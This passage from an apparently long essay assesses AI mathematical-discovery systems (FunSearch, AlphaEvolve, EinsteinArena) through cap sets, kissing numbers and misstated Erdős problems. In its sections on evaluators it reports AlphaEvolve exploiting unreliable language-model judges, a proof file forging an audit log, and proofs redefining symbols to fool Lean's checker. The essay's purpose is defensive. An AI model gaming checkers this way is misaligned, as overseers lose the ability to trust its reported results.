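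As in the hyperplane problem, a count doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Two side-by-side cylinders of radius 1 touch when their axes are exactly 2 apart, and a score that penalizes the difference from 2 is better at 2.0001 than at 2.3. But at 2.0001 the cylinders still don't touch, so an arrangement with an excellent score may not answer the question.

A near miss doesn't show that an exact solution exists nearby. A ten-digit calculator displays both $1782^{12} + 1841^{12}$ and $1922^{12}$ as $2.541210259 \times 10^{39}$, which looks like a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A search that minimized the relative difference between the two sides would score these numbers at less than one part in a billion. But the sum is odd, because it adds an even number to an odd one, and $1922^{12}$ is even, so they can't be equal. Fermat's Last Theorem also rules out an exact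 solution with any other positive whole numbers.

The final object therefore needs an exact check, whatever score guided the search. Claimed records in the kissing number problem, which concerns how many equal spheres can touch a central one, need the same check. One method is to guess the exact numbers behind the decimals, such as 1/3 for 0.33333333, and then test the conditions with fractions. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026), on formulas for simulating physical systems on a grid, warns that a language model may return coefficients that satisfy a constraint only approximately. In that system, the language model proposes only the structure of a formula, and another program calculates the coefficients. The researchers certified selected results by recovering exact fractions.

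Rounding can make even a whole-number answer wrong. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) reports a case where ordinary computer arithmetic gave a bound of 10,000 steps and exact arithmetic required 10,001. Exact recalculation changed none of the published bounds, but it is now required every time.

When a question requires an exact formula, a good approximation can pass a numerical test without answering the question. For example, the sum $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + \dots$ is $\pi^2/6$, and 1.6449340668 matches it to ten decimal places but doesn't show the connection with $\pi$. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) therefore bans numerical approximations and hard-coded constants in submitted formulas. A language model enforces the ban, which may open another loophole, because AlphaEvolve has exploited unreliable answers from cheap language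 models.

### Misstated problems

An evaluator can also perfectly match a written question that is wrong. Erdős Problem 728, from a 1975 paper by Erdős and three co-authors, became the best-known example in January 2026.

The problem is how far $a + b$ can exceed $n$ if $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$, where $n!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. For example, if $n = 10$, $a = 7$ and $b = 5$, the excess is 2, and the condition holds because $10!\,2!$ is 12 times $7!\,5!$. The version on Bloom's website asked whether the excess can be greater than $C \log n$ for any constant $C$, with $a$ and $b$ both larger than some fixed fraction of $n$.

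This has a trivial answer. If $a = b = n$, then $a!\,b!$ and $n!\,(a+b-n)!$ both equal $n!\,n!$, so the first divides the second. The excess $a+b-n$ is then $n$, which eventually outgrows any constant multiple of $\log n$.

*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes how people dealt with the ambiguity. On 4 January, Kevin Barreto announced a Lean proof by Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, which had worked from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof settled one reading of the problem, but nobody could be sure it was the one Erdős had meant. Participants in the website's forum treated the proof as a partial result and agreed on the version they thought he had intended. The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to that version, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a formal proof.

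The new theorem applies to any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1/2. For each choice, infinitely many triples $a, b, n$ satisfy the divisibility condition with an excess between $C_1 \log n$ and $C_2 \log n$, and with $a$ and $b$ both between $\varepsilon n$ and $(1-\varepsilon)n$. The upper limit of $(1-\varepsilon)n$ rules out the trivial answer.

Lean could not have revealed the fault, since a proof of the trivial version would have been valid, so people had to notice it. They agreed on the intended version before the second proof existed, which is reassuring because they could not have been adjusting the question to fit that answer. Even so, they were interpreting a paper that was about fifty years old. The documentation in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* states that the result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended". *AI and Human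 Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists it as an answer to a strengthened formulation of an ambiguous problem.

Faults in the original source are fairly rare. By the time of *Formal Conjectures*, the maintainers had corrected 291 statements that did not have the intended meaning. In 252 of these, the informal statement was accurate but its translation into Lean was wrong. One mistranslation required all of a polynomial's coefficients to be odd. In Lean, $x + 1$ also has a coefficient for $x^2$, $x^3$ and every higher power. These are all 0, which is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the condition. Another 23 errors came from conventions that the source had left unstated, and only 16 came from the source itself.

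A mistranslation doesn't always affect the result. The formal version of Problem 124 contained an unintended extra assumption that could have made the problem easier, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it.

Even a clear official statement of a problem can be broader than the question many people have in mind. *Formal Conjectures* reports OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The prize problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements, and OpenAI proved two of them by showing that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The Lean proof used the collection's formal statement with only minor technical changes, so it answered a question written by other people. But people who mainly wanted to know whether a solution can break down without an outside force still don't have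 an answer.

### Checking the checkers

A second, independent program can catch faults in an evaluator and deliberate attempts to exploit them. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, the original audit relied on a log that listed the assumptions behind each Lean proof. A proof file could print a false entry into this log, so the audit accepted a proof of a contradiction. The researchers found this fault by instructing AI agents to attack the system. They now use a separate program to get the list directly from Lean.

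The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* combine Lean's kernel with two other checking tools and inspect solutions by hand. Among other things, they look for proofs that change the meaning of a symbol so that the kernel accepts something other than the intended theorem. A small risk of bugs in the kernel remains, and developers have already had to fix one. More importantly, all the checkers work from the same formal statement, so if that statement is wrong, they will all accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

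*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind report that only 6.5% of 200 candidate solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and goes too far in suggesting that a complete Lean proof closes this gap. A Lean proof does close it when the fault lies in the argument, but when a candidate answers a trivial reading of the problem, the proof only confirms the answer to that reading.

Every contribution to *Formal Conjectures* has to pass a review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Contributors also write small test statements to check that definitions behave as expected, and automated provers regularly try to prove or disprove the conjectures. A later audit of 100 statements still found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven of these were valid problems and no easier than intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than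 intended, so that a system could get credit for proving too little.

The audit covered no open problems, so its rate of three in a hundred may not apply to them. Even if it does, faulty statements can make up a much larger share of the problems an AI system solves, because the system doesn't solve problems at random. Suppose a system attempts 1,000 open problems, of which 30 have accidentally easy statements. If it solves all 30 and 10 of the others, three-quarters of its successes will come from faulty statements. When the maintainers inspect the results of automated provers by hand, they find that most of the apparent solutions reveal errors in the statements. A team that announces a solved problem therefore needs to have the statement reviewed again after the proof is found, even if experts approved it beforehand. For a case like Problem 728, comparing the formal statement with the published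 one isn't enough, because the published one was at fault.

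## Cap sets: how much of the problem a better bound answers

FunSearch's score for cap sets has none of these faults. The definition of a cap set is unambiguous, and the evaluator checks it exactly. Cap sets are therefore a clean test of premise 3, which says that a higher score is progress on what made the question matter. Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported a record-size cap set in dimension 8 and a record lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension. But the new cap set did not help improve the bound on growth, and mathematicians had settled the most famous question about cap sets seven years earlier.

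### Record sizes and the growth rate

Let $c_n$ be the size of the largest cap set in dimension $n$. Writing each point of one cap set in front of each point of another gives a cap set in a higher dimension. (If three combined points formed a line, their coordinates would add up to multiples of 3 in both halves. In a cap set this happens only when all three halves are the same point.) So $c_{m+n}$ is at least $c_m c_n$, and it follows that $c_n^{1/n}$ approaches a limit, the growth rate

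$$\gamma = \lim_{n\to\infty} c_n^{1/n},$$

which no single value of $c_n^{1/n}$ exceeds. Roughly speaking, the largest cap set in a high dimension $n$ has $\gamma^n$ points.

A cap set with $s$ points in dimension $n$ therefore proves that $\gamma$ is at least $s^{1/n}$. Holden (2026), in *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$*, lists the largest known cap sets up to dimension 11, including new ones in dimensions 9 and 11. Taking roots gives these bounds:

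| Dimension | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known cap set | 9 | 20 | 45 | 112 | 236 | 512 | 1104 | 2432 | 5744 |
| Lower bound on $\gamma$ | 2.080 | 2.115 | 2.141 | 2.196 | 2.183 | 2.181 | 2.178 | 2.181 | 2.197 |

FunSearch's 512-point cap set in dimension 8 beat the previous record of 496 points but did not improve the best lower bound on the growth rate $\gamma$. It gives a bound of 2.181, which is weaker than both the 2.196 from Raymond Hill's 112-point cap set of 1973 and the best bound at the time, 2.2180, from Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2023). A cap set in dimension 8 would need at least 586 points to beat 2.2180 directly.

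No single cap set can give a bound equal to $\gamma$. Hametner and Tyrrell (2026) proved in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* that every cap set leads to another one, in some higher dimension, that gives a strictly better bound.

### How FunSearch builds a cap set

People wrote most of the program that FunSearch runs. The program lists all the points, sorts them by priority, and adds each one in order unless it completes a line. FunSearch changes only the priority function, which gives each point a number.

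The starting function gives every point the priority 0. The program then goes through the points in a fixed order and ends up with those whose coordinates are all 1 or 2, or 256 points in dimension 8. In dimension 3, a function that gave priority 1 to the points $(x, y, x^2+y^2)$ and 0 to the rest would do better. The program would take those nine points first, and nine is the maximum.

Codey, a language model, proposes the new functions. Each prompt shows it two high-scoring functions, labelled version 0 and version 1 in order of score, followed by the first line of a version 2 for it to complete. The system keeps several separate populations of functions. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good function in one of the surviving populations, to avoid continuing searches that have got stuck. Even so, only 4 of 140 runs found a cap set of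 512 points.

The winning function depends on whether certain pairs of coordinates match. Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified it by hand into a recipe with four groups of 128 points. One group contains the points with no 0s in which at least two of three particular pairs of coordinates match. These are half of the 256 points with no 0s.

### How a list of words bounds the growth rate

The better bounds on $\gamma$ came from a separate search with a different score. Yves Edel had developed a way to combine small cap sets into very large ones using a list of words in the letters 0, 1 and 2. Each letter stands for a small cap set, and each word determines which of them goes in each block of coordinates. A list that meets certain conditions is called an admissible set. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) explains that improving the bound on $\gamma$ meant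 searching for larger admissible sets.

A small case of Hametner and Tyrrell's construction shows how this works. Let each block have two coordinates, and let the letters stand for these sets:

- 0 is the single point (0,0).
- 1 is the four points with no zero coordinate: (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2).
- 2 is the four points with exactly one zero coordinate: (0,1), (0,2), (1,0) and (2,0).

The five words 02222, 10222, 11022, 11102 and 11110 each have four non-zero letters, so each produces $4^4 = 256$ points in dimension 10, for a total of 1,280.

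To see that these points contain no line, suppose three of them add up to zero (modulo 3) in every block. If all three come from the same word, they must be the same point, because each letter stands for a cap set. If exactly two come from the same word, then in the block where that word has its 0, those two points are (0,0) and the third isn't, so the sum isn't zero. If they come from three different words, then in the block where the middle word of the three has its 0, one of the remaining points has no zero coordinate and the other has exactly one, so they can't cancel.

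Combining five copies of the four-point cap set in the ordinary way gives only 1,024 points in dimension 10, and a bound of 2. The 1,280 points raise the bound to 2.045. Eleven words of the same pattern raise it to 2.094, above the bound from the nine-point set. Larger cap sets exist in these dimensions, but the example shows how a finite list of words can improve a bound that applies to every high dimension.

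Every word in an admissible set has the same number of non-zero letters, and no two words have their zeros in the same places. Any three words must also have a position where their letters are 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 0 and 1, or 0, 0 and 2. FunSearch built these sets with the same greedy method, and the score was the number of words. For words of length 12 with seven non-zero letters, it found a complete set of 792 words, one for each way of placing the zeros. That raised the lower bound on $\gamma$ from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

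For a fixed length and number of zeros, a larger list gives a better bound on $\gamma$, so this score tracks the growth rate, unlike the number of points in dimension 8. Both searches used the same system, and the people using it decided which quantity to improve.

### The symmetry in the code

The function behind the 792 words treated the 12 positions as four groups of three. Romera-Paredes and colleagues checked the words and found that rotating the letters within any group leaves the list unchanged. Davis credits Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper and a leading expert on cap sets, with noticing this.

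The researchers then restricted FunSearch to lists with this kind of symmetry. Three letters have 27 possible arrangements, which fall into 11 classes under rotation. The 531,441 words of length 12 therefore fall into $11^4 = 14{,}641$ classes. The smaller search allowed FunSearch to handle longer words. It found a complete list of 3,003 words of length 15, which gives a bound of 2.2194. For length 24, it found 237,984 of a possible 346,104 words, and this incomplete list gives a bound of 2.2202.

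The bound rose by 0.0022 in total, but only 0.0004 of that came before anyone had read the code. Davis considers this exchange the most interesting part of the project and gives Ellenberg "99.99% of the credit" for it. That seems to give the program too little credit, since it produced a symmetric list nobody had asked for and later found the longer lists. But the symmetry would have gone unused if nobody had recognized it.

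### How far the bound has moved

The best upper bound on $\gamma$ is about 2.755, usually rounded up to 2.756. Before FunSearch, the gap between this and the best lower bound was about 0.538, and FunSearch closed 0.4% of it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues correctly call this the largest improvement to the lower bound in 20 years, but their list of bounds contains only one other improvement in that time, Tyrrell's, which raised Edel's bound from 2.2173 to 2.2180. They also acknowledge that the new bound is still far from the upper bound.

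Small changes in $\gamma$ compound as the dimension grows. If we take the bounds at face value in dimension 1,000, FunSearch made the largest known cap set about 2.7 times as big, but the upper bound is still about $10^{94}$ times larger than that set.

Others have since passed 2.2202, although sources disagree about the record. *X-evolve* (2025), which also combines a language model with an evolutionary search, reports 1,270,863 words of length 27 and a bound of 2.2203. Hametner and Tyrrell gave 2.2203 as the record in June 2026, although Croot, Lev and Pach had already cited a bound of 2.2208 from an unpublished manuscript by Eric Naslund in *Past and Future of the Cap Set Problem* (2024). Naslund announced 2.22175 in September 2026.

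Two months later, Lu (2026) claimed a bound of 2.2292 in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets*. That would be 0.009 above FunSearch's bound, a gain about four times as large as FunSearch's own. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its long proof relies on large computations. Lu supplies programs for repeating the computations, but the bound should count as a claim until other mathematicians have checked the argument. Even if the bound is correct, about 98% of the gap that existed before FunSearch would remain.

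Hametner and Tyrrell's theorem also improves the record, but they calculated that applying it to the bound of 2.2203 would change the 452nd decimal place, and they say the improvement has no quantitative use. The theorem matters because it proves that some improvement is always possible. Mathematicians had asked whether one cap set might be the best building block for all dimensions, and Tyrrell had put the question to a conference two years earlier. A search that ranked results by their bound on $\gamma$ would have placed this theorem far below FunSearch's lists.

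### The question that was famous

Tao made his remark about his favourite open question in a 2007 post on his blog. *Two new blogs, two unsolved problems* (2007), written a week later, describes him as asking about the asymptotics of cap sets, meaning how their maximum size behaves in high dimensions.

In a footnote to his review, Davis writes that Tao mainly hoped to learn whether cap sets can fill a constant share of the space, so that $c_n/3^n$ stays above some positive number. Davis says Ellenberg and Gijswijt answered this in 2017. But the question can't have been open in 2007, because Roy Meshulam had proved in 1995 that a cap set has at most a constant times $3^n/n$ points. Its share of the space is therefore at most a constant divided by $n$, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

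Meshulam's bound left open whether $\gamma$ is less than 3. If cap sets with $3^n/n$ points existed, they would fill only a hundredth of the space in dimension 100, but the $n$th root of their size would be 2.865. In dimension 1,000 it would be 2.979, and it would keep rising towards 3. So the share of the space they fill can shrink to zero even if the growth rate is 3, the maximum. Michael Bateman and Nets Katz later replaced $n$ with a slightly higher power of $n$, which has the same limitation. *Polynomial Prestidigitation* (2016) notes that the bounds known before that year improved on $3^n$ by at most a factor of a power of $n$.

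Ellenberg and Gijswijt proved in 2016 that $\gamma$ is less than 2.756, by adapting a method that Croot, Lev and Pach had just used on a related problem. Croot and colleagues outline a version of the argument due to Tao. It uses the polynomial

$$f(x,y,z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-(x_i+y_i+z_i)^2\right),$$

with arithmetic modulo 3. Every non-zero square is 1 modulo 3, so $f$ equals 1 when $x+y+z$ is zero in every coordinate, and 0 otherwise. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ all belong to a cap set, $f$ is 1 only when they are the same point.

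Tao showed that, on a set of $N$ points, such a function can't be written as a sum of fewer than $N$ pieces, each a function of one of the three variables times a function of the other two. But $f$ has degree $2n$, so in each of its terms at least one of $x$, $y$ and $z$ has degree at most $2n/3$. Grouping the terms by that low-degree factor gives at most $3M$ pieces, where $M$ is the number of products of $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that have total degree at most $2n/3$ and use no variable more than twice. A cap set therefore has at most $3M$ points. In dimension 6, $M$ is 168, so the bound is 504, far above the true maximum of 112. But $M$ grows only about as fast as $2.755^n$, so $\gamma$ is less than 3.

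The results that followed drew on this upper bound or the method behind it, and a better lower bound on $\gamma$ gives none of them. One result concerns families of subsets of an $n$-element set in which no three subsets have the same overlap in every pair. Mathematicians already knew how to turn an upper bound on cap sets into a bound on these families, so the new bound showed that such a family has fewer than about $1.938^n$ members. Naslund and Will Sawin then applied the method directly and got about $1.890^n$. Others used the method to rule out one proposed way of multiplying large matrices quickly.

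Before 2016, a search for constructions could in principle have settled the famous question the other way, by finding cap sets whose growth rates approached 3. Ellenberg and Gijswijt's proof had ruled this out by the time FunSearch ran. The exact value of $\gamma$, then known to lie between 2.2180 and 2.756, is still an open question, and FunSearch made a little progress on it. So premise 3 holds weakly for the growth rate, but it fails if cap sets matter because of the question that Ellenberg and Gijswijt settled or the results that followed from their proof.

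Croot and colleagues end their survey with a list of questions worth pursuing, none of which is about finding larger cap sets. Most are about how far the algebraic method extends, which is unsurprising because they helped invent it. Still, the survey covers all the improvements to the lower bound, including FunSearch's, in a few lines.

### What the readable program was worth

Davis considered FunSearch's results only moderately interesting, and saw no clear case that it had contributed much more to mathematics than earlier AI systems. He admitted he couldn't say how significant Tao or other mathematicians would find the results. He was more confident in his criticism of how the system uses its language model. He argued that an AI with superhuman mathematical ability would have no chance to use that ability in the model's place, because nobody would tell it what the functions are for.

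This slightly understates how much information the model gets about the problem. From the paper's description, the prompts omit the evaluator and the greedy procedure but keep the comment at the top of the program, "Finds large cap sets". Romera-Paredes and colleagues still largely agree with him. They believe the model makes little use of context and is best seen as a source of varied, valid programs that occasionally contain an interesting idea.

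The model did make the search much faster. In one test, the researchers replaced the model with hand-written rules for altering the priority function. Davis reports that this version needed more than a million attempts to get within 800 points of the best possible score. FunSearch's best run started 1,161 points short, was 468 short after 840 calls to the model and 75 short after 88,548, and reached the maximum after 1,732,100. The model's suggestions were therefore far better than random changes, but this doesn't show that it understood anything about cap sets. The value of the result doesn't depend on such understanding, because the inheritance argument applies however the search works.

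Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that another advantage of searching for programs is that people can read the answer. The incomplete list for length 24 has more than 200,000 words, but the program that generates it takes only a few lines. Davis partly agrees, and points out that Ellenberg could not have found the symmetry if the system had stored its method in a form nobody could read. Most of the gain in the bound came from that discovery, so the code was more valuable here than the score it achieved.

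Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that their simplified recipe for FunSearch's cap set in dimension 8 was strikingly similar to Hill's cap set in dimension 6. Holden has since explained the resemblance, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for some help in exploring examples and preparing the paper. His method applies to a cap set of $s$ points that stays the same when two chosen coordinates change sign. If $c$ of its points have 0 in both those coordinates, the method produces a cap set of $4(s+c)$ points in two more dimensions. Hill's cap set has $s = 112$ and $c = 16$, so the method gives 512 points in dimension 8. This is FunSearch's cap set, up to a change of coordinates. The 236-point cap set in dimension 7 has 40 points with 0 in both chosen coordinates, so the method gives Holden's record of 1,104 points in dimension 9.

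Lu's proof also uses the same 512 points. Deleting one coordinate projects them into dimension 7, where 160 positions receive two points each. These 160 positions form the core of one of the two sets from which Lu builds much larger cap sets. If the proof is correct, a record that had no effect on the growth rate in 2023 has since helped raise it by more than FunSearch's own lists did. Lu worked from a file listing the points, so this use of the record didn't depend on the program being readable.

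## Kissing numbers: what a new record shows

The kissing number problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In the plane, the answer is 6. In three dimensions, David Gregory thought a 13th sphere might fit, while Isaac Newton thought the limit was 12 (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Nobody proved Newton right until the 1950s. Google DeepMind (2025) used this problem in its announcement of AlphaEvolve as an example of the system's progress on open questions. AlphaEvolve had found an arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11, where the record was 592. One sphere is the smallest possible improvement, which makes this a hard case for premise 3.

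### The dimensions with an answer

*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists the only dimensions with a known kissing number: 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. The values are 2, 6, 12, 24, 240 and 196,560, respectively.

Some of these arrangements are easy to write down. In dimension 3, one arrangement uses every vector with two coordinates equal to 1 or −1 and the third equal to 0, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Spheres in these 12 directions fit around the central one. The same construction gives 24 vectors in dimension 4, which is the maximum, and 40 in dimension 5, which matches the best known value.

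In dimension 8 the recipe gives only 112 vectors. Doubling them makes their non-zero coordinates 2 or −2 and their length $\sqrt 8$, which is also the length of every vector whose eight coordinates are all 1 or −1. Adding the 128 of these that have an even number of minus signs brings the total to 240. The even-number rule is a simple error-detecting code, since changing one sign breaks it. Any two of the 128 vectors therefore differ in at least two places, which keeps their spheres from overlapping.

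These 240 vectors are the shortest in E8, a lattice (a regularly repeating pattern of points). The 196,560 vectors in dimension 24 come from the Leech lattice. Much of the problem's appeal lies in these two exceptional cases, where the upper bound equals the size of the construction. As Cohn and Elkies explain, Odlyzko and Sloane, and independently Levenshtein, proved both upper bounds with linear programming, a standard optimization method. That method is too weak to settle even dimension 4, but Oleg Musin announced a proof for that dimension in 2003 using a modified version.

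Kissing arrangements are also useful in communications. A transmitter with constant power can represent each signal as a point on a sphere, and a receiver can tell two signals apart more easily if the angle between them is large. Each extra sphere in the arrangement adds one signal. AlphaEvolve's improvement from 592 to 593 raises the information carried by each signal from about 9.209 bits to about 9.212, which an engineer would hardly notice.

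### Checking an arrangement exactly

If all the spheres have radius 1, the centres of the outer ones are at distance 2 from the centre of the middle one. Two outer spheres don't overlap if their centres are at least 2 apart, which means the angle between their directions from the middle is at least 60°. Only the directions matter, so a list of vectors of any lengths can describe an arrangement.

Integer coordinates avoid rounding, which can hide a tiny overlap. If no vector in a list is zero and the shortest distance between any two is at least the length of the longest vector, then rescaling each vector to length 2 gives a valid arrangement.

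To prove this, take two of the vectors, with lengths $a \ge b$ and angle $\theta$ between them. The square of the distance between them is at least $a^2$, so

$$a^2 + b^2 - 2ab\cos\theta \ge a^2.$$

Subtracting $a^2$ from both sides and dividing by $2ab$ gives

$$\cos\theta \le \frac{b}{2a} \le \frac12,$$

so the angle is at least 60°.

A program can compare squared lengths with squared distances, which are all whole numbers. In the three-dimensional example, every vector has squared length 2. The closest pairs, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), have squared distance 2, so the list passes. For 593 vectors, the program checks 175,528 pairs, which takes very little time. AlphaEvolve worked with integer vectors. *GigaEvo* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind and uses the same formulation.

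A list that passes is valid, but a valid arrangement may have no integer version that passes. For example, six coins around a seventh leave exactly 60° between neighbours. No two integer vectors in the plane form that angle, because the tangent of the angle between them is either rational or, at 90°, undefined, while the tangent of 60° is $\sqrt 3$, which is irrational. If an arrangement has a little slack, one can multiply its coordinates by a large number, round them to integers and test the result. When many spheres touch exactly, rounding may make some of them overlap.

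### From 592 to 604

The best upper bound in dimension 11 was 868 when AlphaEvolve found its arrangement. The arrangement therefore narrowed the gap between the lower and upper bounds from 276 to 275. Georgiev and colleagues had no framework for using AlphaEvolve to establish strong upper bounds.

The lower bound had stood at 582 for about 40 years before Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in 2022. AlphaEvolve's later record of 593 lasted only 11 months. The next record came from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents run by different people submit answers to open problems, download each other's best solutions and discuss them. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agents did it.

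The site asked for 594 vectors and scored each submission by its total overlap, so a valid arrangement needed a score of exactly 0. The agents stayed near 0.156 for a long time, making small improvements to similar arrangements. Then one submitted a different arrangement that scored 0.0119, and others began to refine it. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) dates this drop to 8 April 2026 and says that the organizers had to improve the verifier overnight because ordinary computer arithmetic wasn't precise enough, eventually upgrading it to 80 digits.

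An agent called KawaiiCorgi found an easier quantity to minimize. The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length 2, it equals $4\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so two outer spheres touch when the inner product is 2 and overlap when it is larger. The agent minimized the squared differences from 2, which reduced the overlap to around $10^{-50}$.

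The arrangement still wasn't valid, but the agent noticed that most of the inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It made these values exact and obtained a valid arrangement of 594 spheres.

Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result. The agents reached 600 vectors fairly easily with the same method, and one agent found that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 vectors shared a set of 496. It then searched for vectors with non-integer coordinates that could be added to this set, and reached 604.

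The final arrangement is simple enough to check by hand. Every vector has length 2, so no two may have an inner product above 2. The construction groups the first eight coordinates into four pairs and treats the last three separately. The 604 vectors are of four kinds:

- 16 have a single non-zero coordinate, equal to 2 or −2, among the first eight.
- 480 have four non-zero coordinates, each 1 or −1. There are 30 choices of positions, no two of which share more than two coordinates, and 16 choices of signs for each.
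- 96 have 1 or −1 in both coordinates of one pair, and $\pm\sqrt2\,u$ in the last three coordinates, where $u$ is one of the perpendicular unit vectors $\frac13(2,1,2)$, $\frac13(2,-2,-1)$ and $\frac13(1,2,-2)$.
- 12 are zero in the first eight coordinates and have $\sqrt2(\pm u \pm u')$ in the last three, where $u$ and $u'$ are two of those unit vectors.

The tilt of the three unit vectors makes room for the last two kinds. Some of the 480 vectors have one non-zero coordinate among the last three and at most one in each of the four pairs. If the unit vectors pointed along the coordinate axes, such a vector could have an inner product of $1+\sqrt2$, or about 2.41, with one of the 96, and their spheres would overlap. But no coordinate of the tilted vectors is larger than 2/3, so the inner product is at most $1+\frac23\sqrt2$, or about 1.94. With one of the 12, it is at most $\frac43\sqrt2$,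 or about 1.89.

Yang and colleagues still gave 604 as the record in late September 2026. They also note reports from The Station, another system in which many AI agents work together, of exact 604-point arrangements and theorems about their structure. Since AlphaEvolve began, the lower bound has risen by 12, about 4% of the gap at that time.

### What a pattern adds to a record

For comparison, Cohn and Li (2024) improved the lower bounds in dimensions 17 to 21. John Leech's old records were cross-sections of the arrangement in dimension 24. Cohn and Li changed the signs of some coordinates, which made room for between 256 and 2,048 more spheres in each dimension.

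Their description let other people build on the construction. In *A new lower bound for the kissing number in 19 dimensions*, Ho (2026) extended it with an explicit code, adding 256 spheres for a total of 11,948. A good pattern can also improve several bounds at once. *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) uses one family of lines in dimension 48 to build arrangements in all thirteen dimensions, so each new line in the family raises all thirteen bounds.

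AlphaEvolve's 593 vectors came from a numerical search, and a list of coordinates gives the next person much less to extend. The vectors prove that 592 was not the maximum, which would have been important if specialists had believed it was, but they had little reason to. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, Ganzhinov had searched only highly symmetric arrangements. He considered the bound in dimension 11 still quite weak and expected it to rise well beyond 600. He made these comments in October 2025, after AlphaEvolve's result, so they don't establish what he expected beforehand. But a search limited to symmetric arrangements gives no reason to think its best result is the maximum.

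Still, a numerical record can overturn a belief that people do hold, or give theorists something to explain. Dimension 12 is a better example than dimension 11. Its lower bound stayed at 840 while people improved the bounds in dimensions 10, 11, 13 and 14. *GigaEvo* tried to beat 840 and failed. *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) first showed that there are infinitely many different arrangements of 840 spheres, then used their structure to choose a starting point for a numerical search, which found an arrangement of 841. Theoretical work soon followed. *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) cites a paper by Takhanov on a construction behind the 841-point arrangement that uses quaternions, which are numbers with four components.

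Yang and colleagues credit PackingStar, a reinforcement-learning system, with new arrangements in dimensions 25 to 31. Some of them lack a symmetry that researchers had long favoured, in which every sphere has another directly opposite it. People then studied the patterns in these arrangements and devised better constructions.

AlphaEvolve's result in dimension 11 refuted a claim about one number and left open whether a different symmetric arrangement could do better. Since an unrestricted search had beaten a highly symmetric arrangement, someone might have guessed that the best arrangements in that dimension are irregular. The orderly arrangement of 604 makes that guess look premature.

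The size of a gain is also a poor guide to whether it has an explanation. Yang and colleagues raised the bound in dimension 25 from 197,579 to 197,580 by moving a whole layer of 552 points while keeping the distances within the layer fixed, which opened a space for one more point. This gain would score the same as AlphaEvolve's on a leaderboard that counts spheres, although it comes with a method that people can try on other arrangements. Bianchi and colleagues worry that public leaderboards may steer agents towards quick score gains and away from slower but more promising ideas.

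Premise 3 therefore holds for AlphaEvolve's record only in the narrow sense that the lower bound rose by one. The record seems to have contributed to later work mainly by setting a number to beat. EinsteinArena's target was 594 vectors because AlphaEvolve had reached 593, but the breakthrough there came when an agent tried a different arrangement, and the later gains came from working out that arrangement's structure.

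## Graph-theory conjectures: what a counterexample is worth

A counterexample settles a conjecture completely, whereas a new record for cap sets or kissing numbers moves a bound a little. Once the score crosses the conjectured threshold, nobody can object that the gain was too small, so premise 3 is rarely in doubt. The significance depends on whether the conjecture mattered (premise 1) and whether people get what they wanted from the answer (premise 4). Premise 1 is weak for the conjecture Wagner used to introduce his method. It is very strong for Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in 2026, and the doubts about that result concern premise 4.

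### From an inequality to a score

Many conjectures in graph theory state that one quantity of a graph is never larger than another. A search program can use the first quantity minus the second as its score, so any graph with a positive score is a counterexample. In *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach*, Ghebleh, Al-Yakoob and colleagues (2024) built a faster version of Wagner's program, which uses this kind of score.

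Wagner introduced his method with a conjecture about connected graphs with $n \ge 3$ vertices:

$$\lambda_1 + \mu \ge \sqrt{n-1} + 1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the matching number, the largest number of edges with no two sharing a vertex, and $\lambda_1$ is the graph's largest eigenvalue. If the graph is connected, we can give every vertex a positive number so that the sum of its neighbours' numbers is the same multiple of its own number at every vertex. That multiple is $\lambda_1$.

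A star, which has one centre joined to $n-1$ leaves, gives equality. Assign 1 to each leaf and $\sqrt{n-1}$ to the centre. A leaf's only neighbour has the value $\sqrt{n-1}$, and the values on the centre's neighbours add up to $n-1$, so in both cases the sum is $\sqrt{n-1}$ times the vertex's own value. All the edges meet at the centre, so $\mu = 1$.

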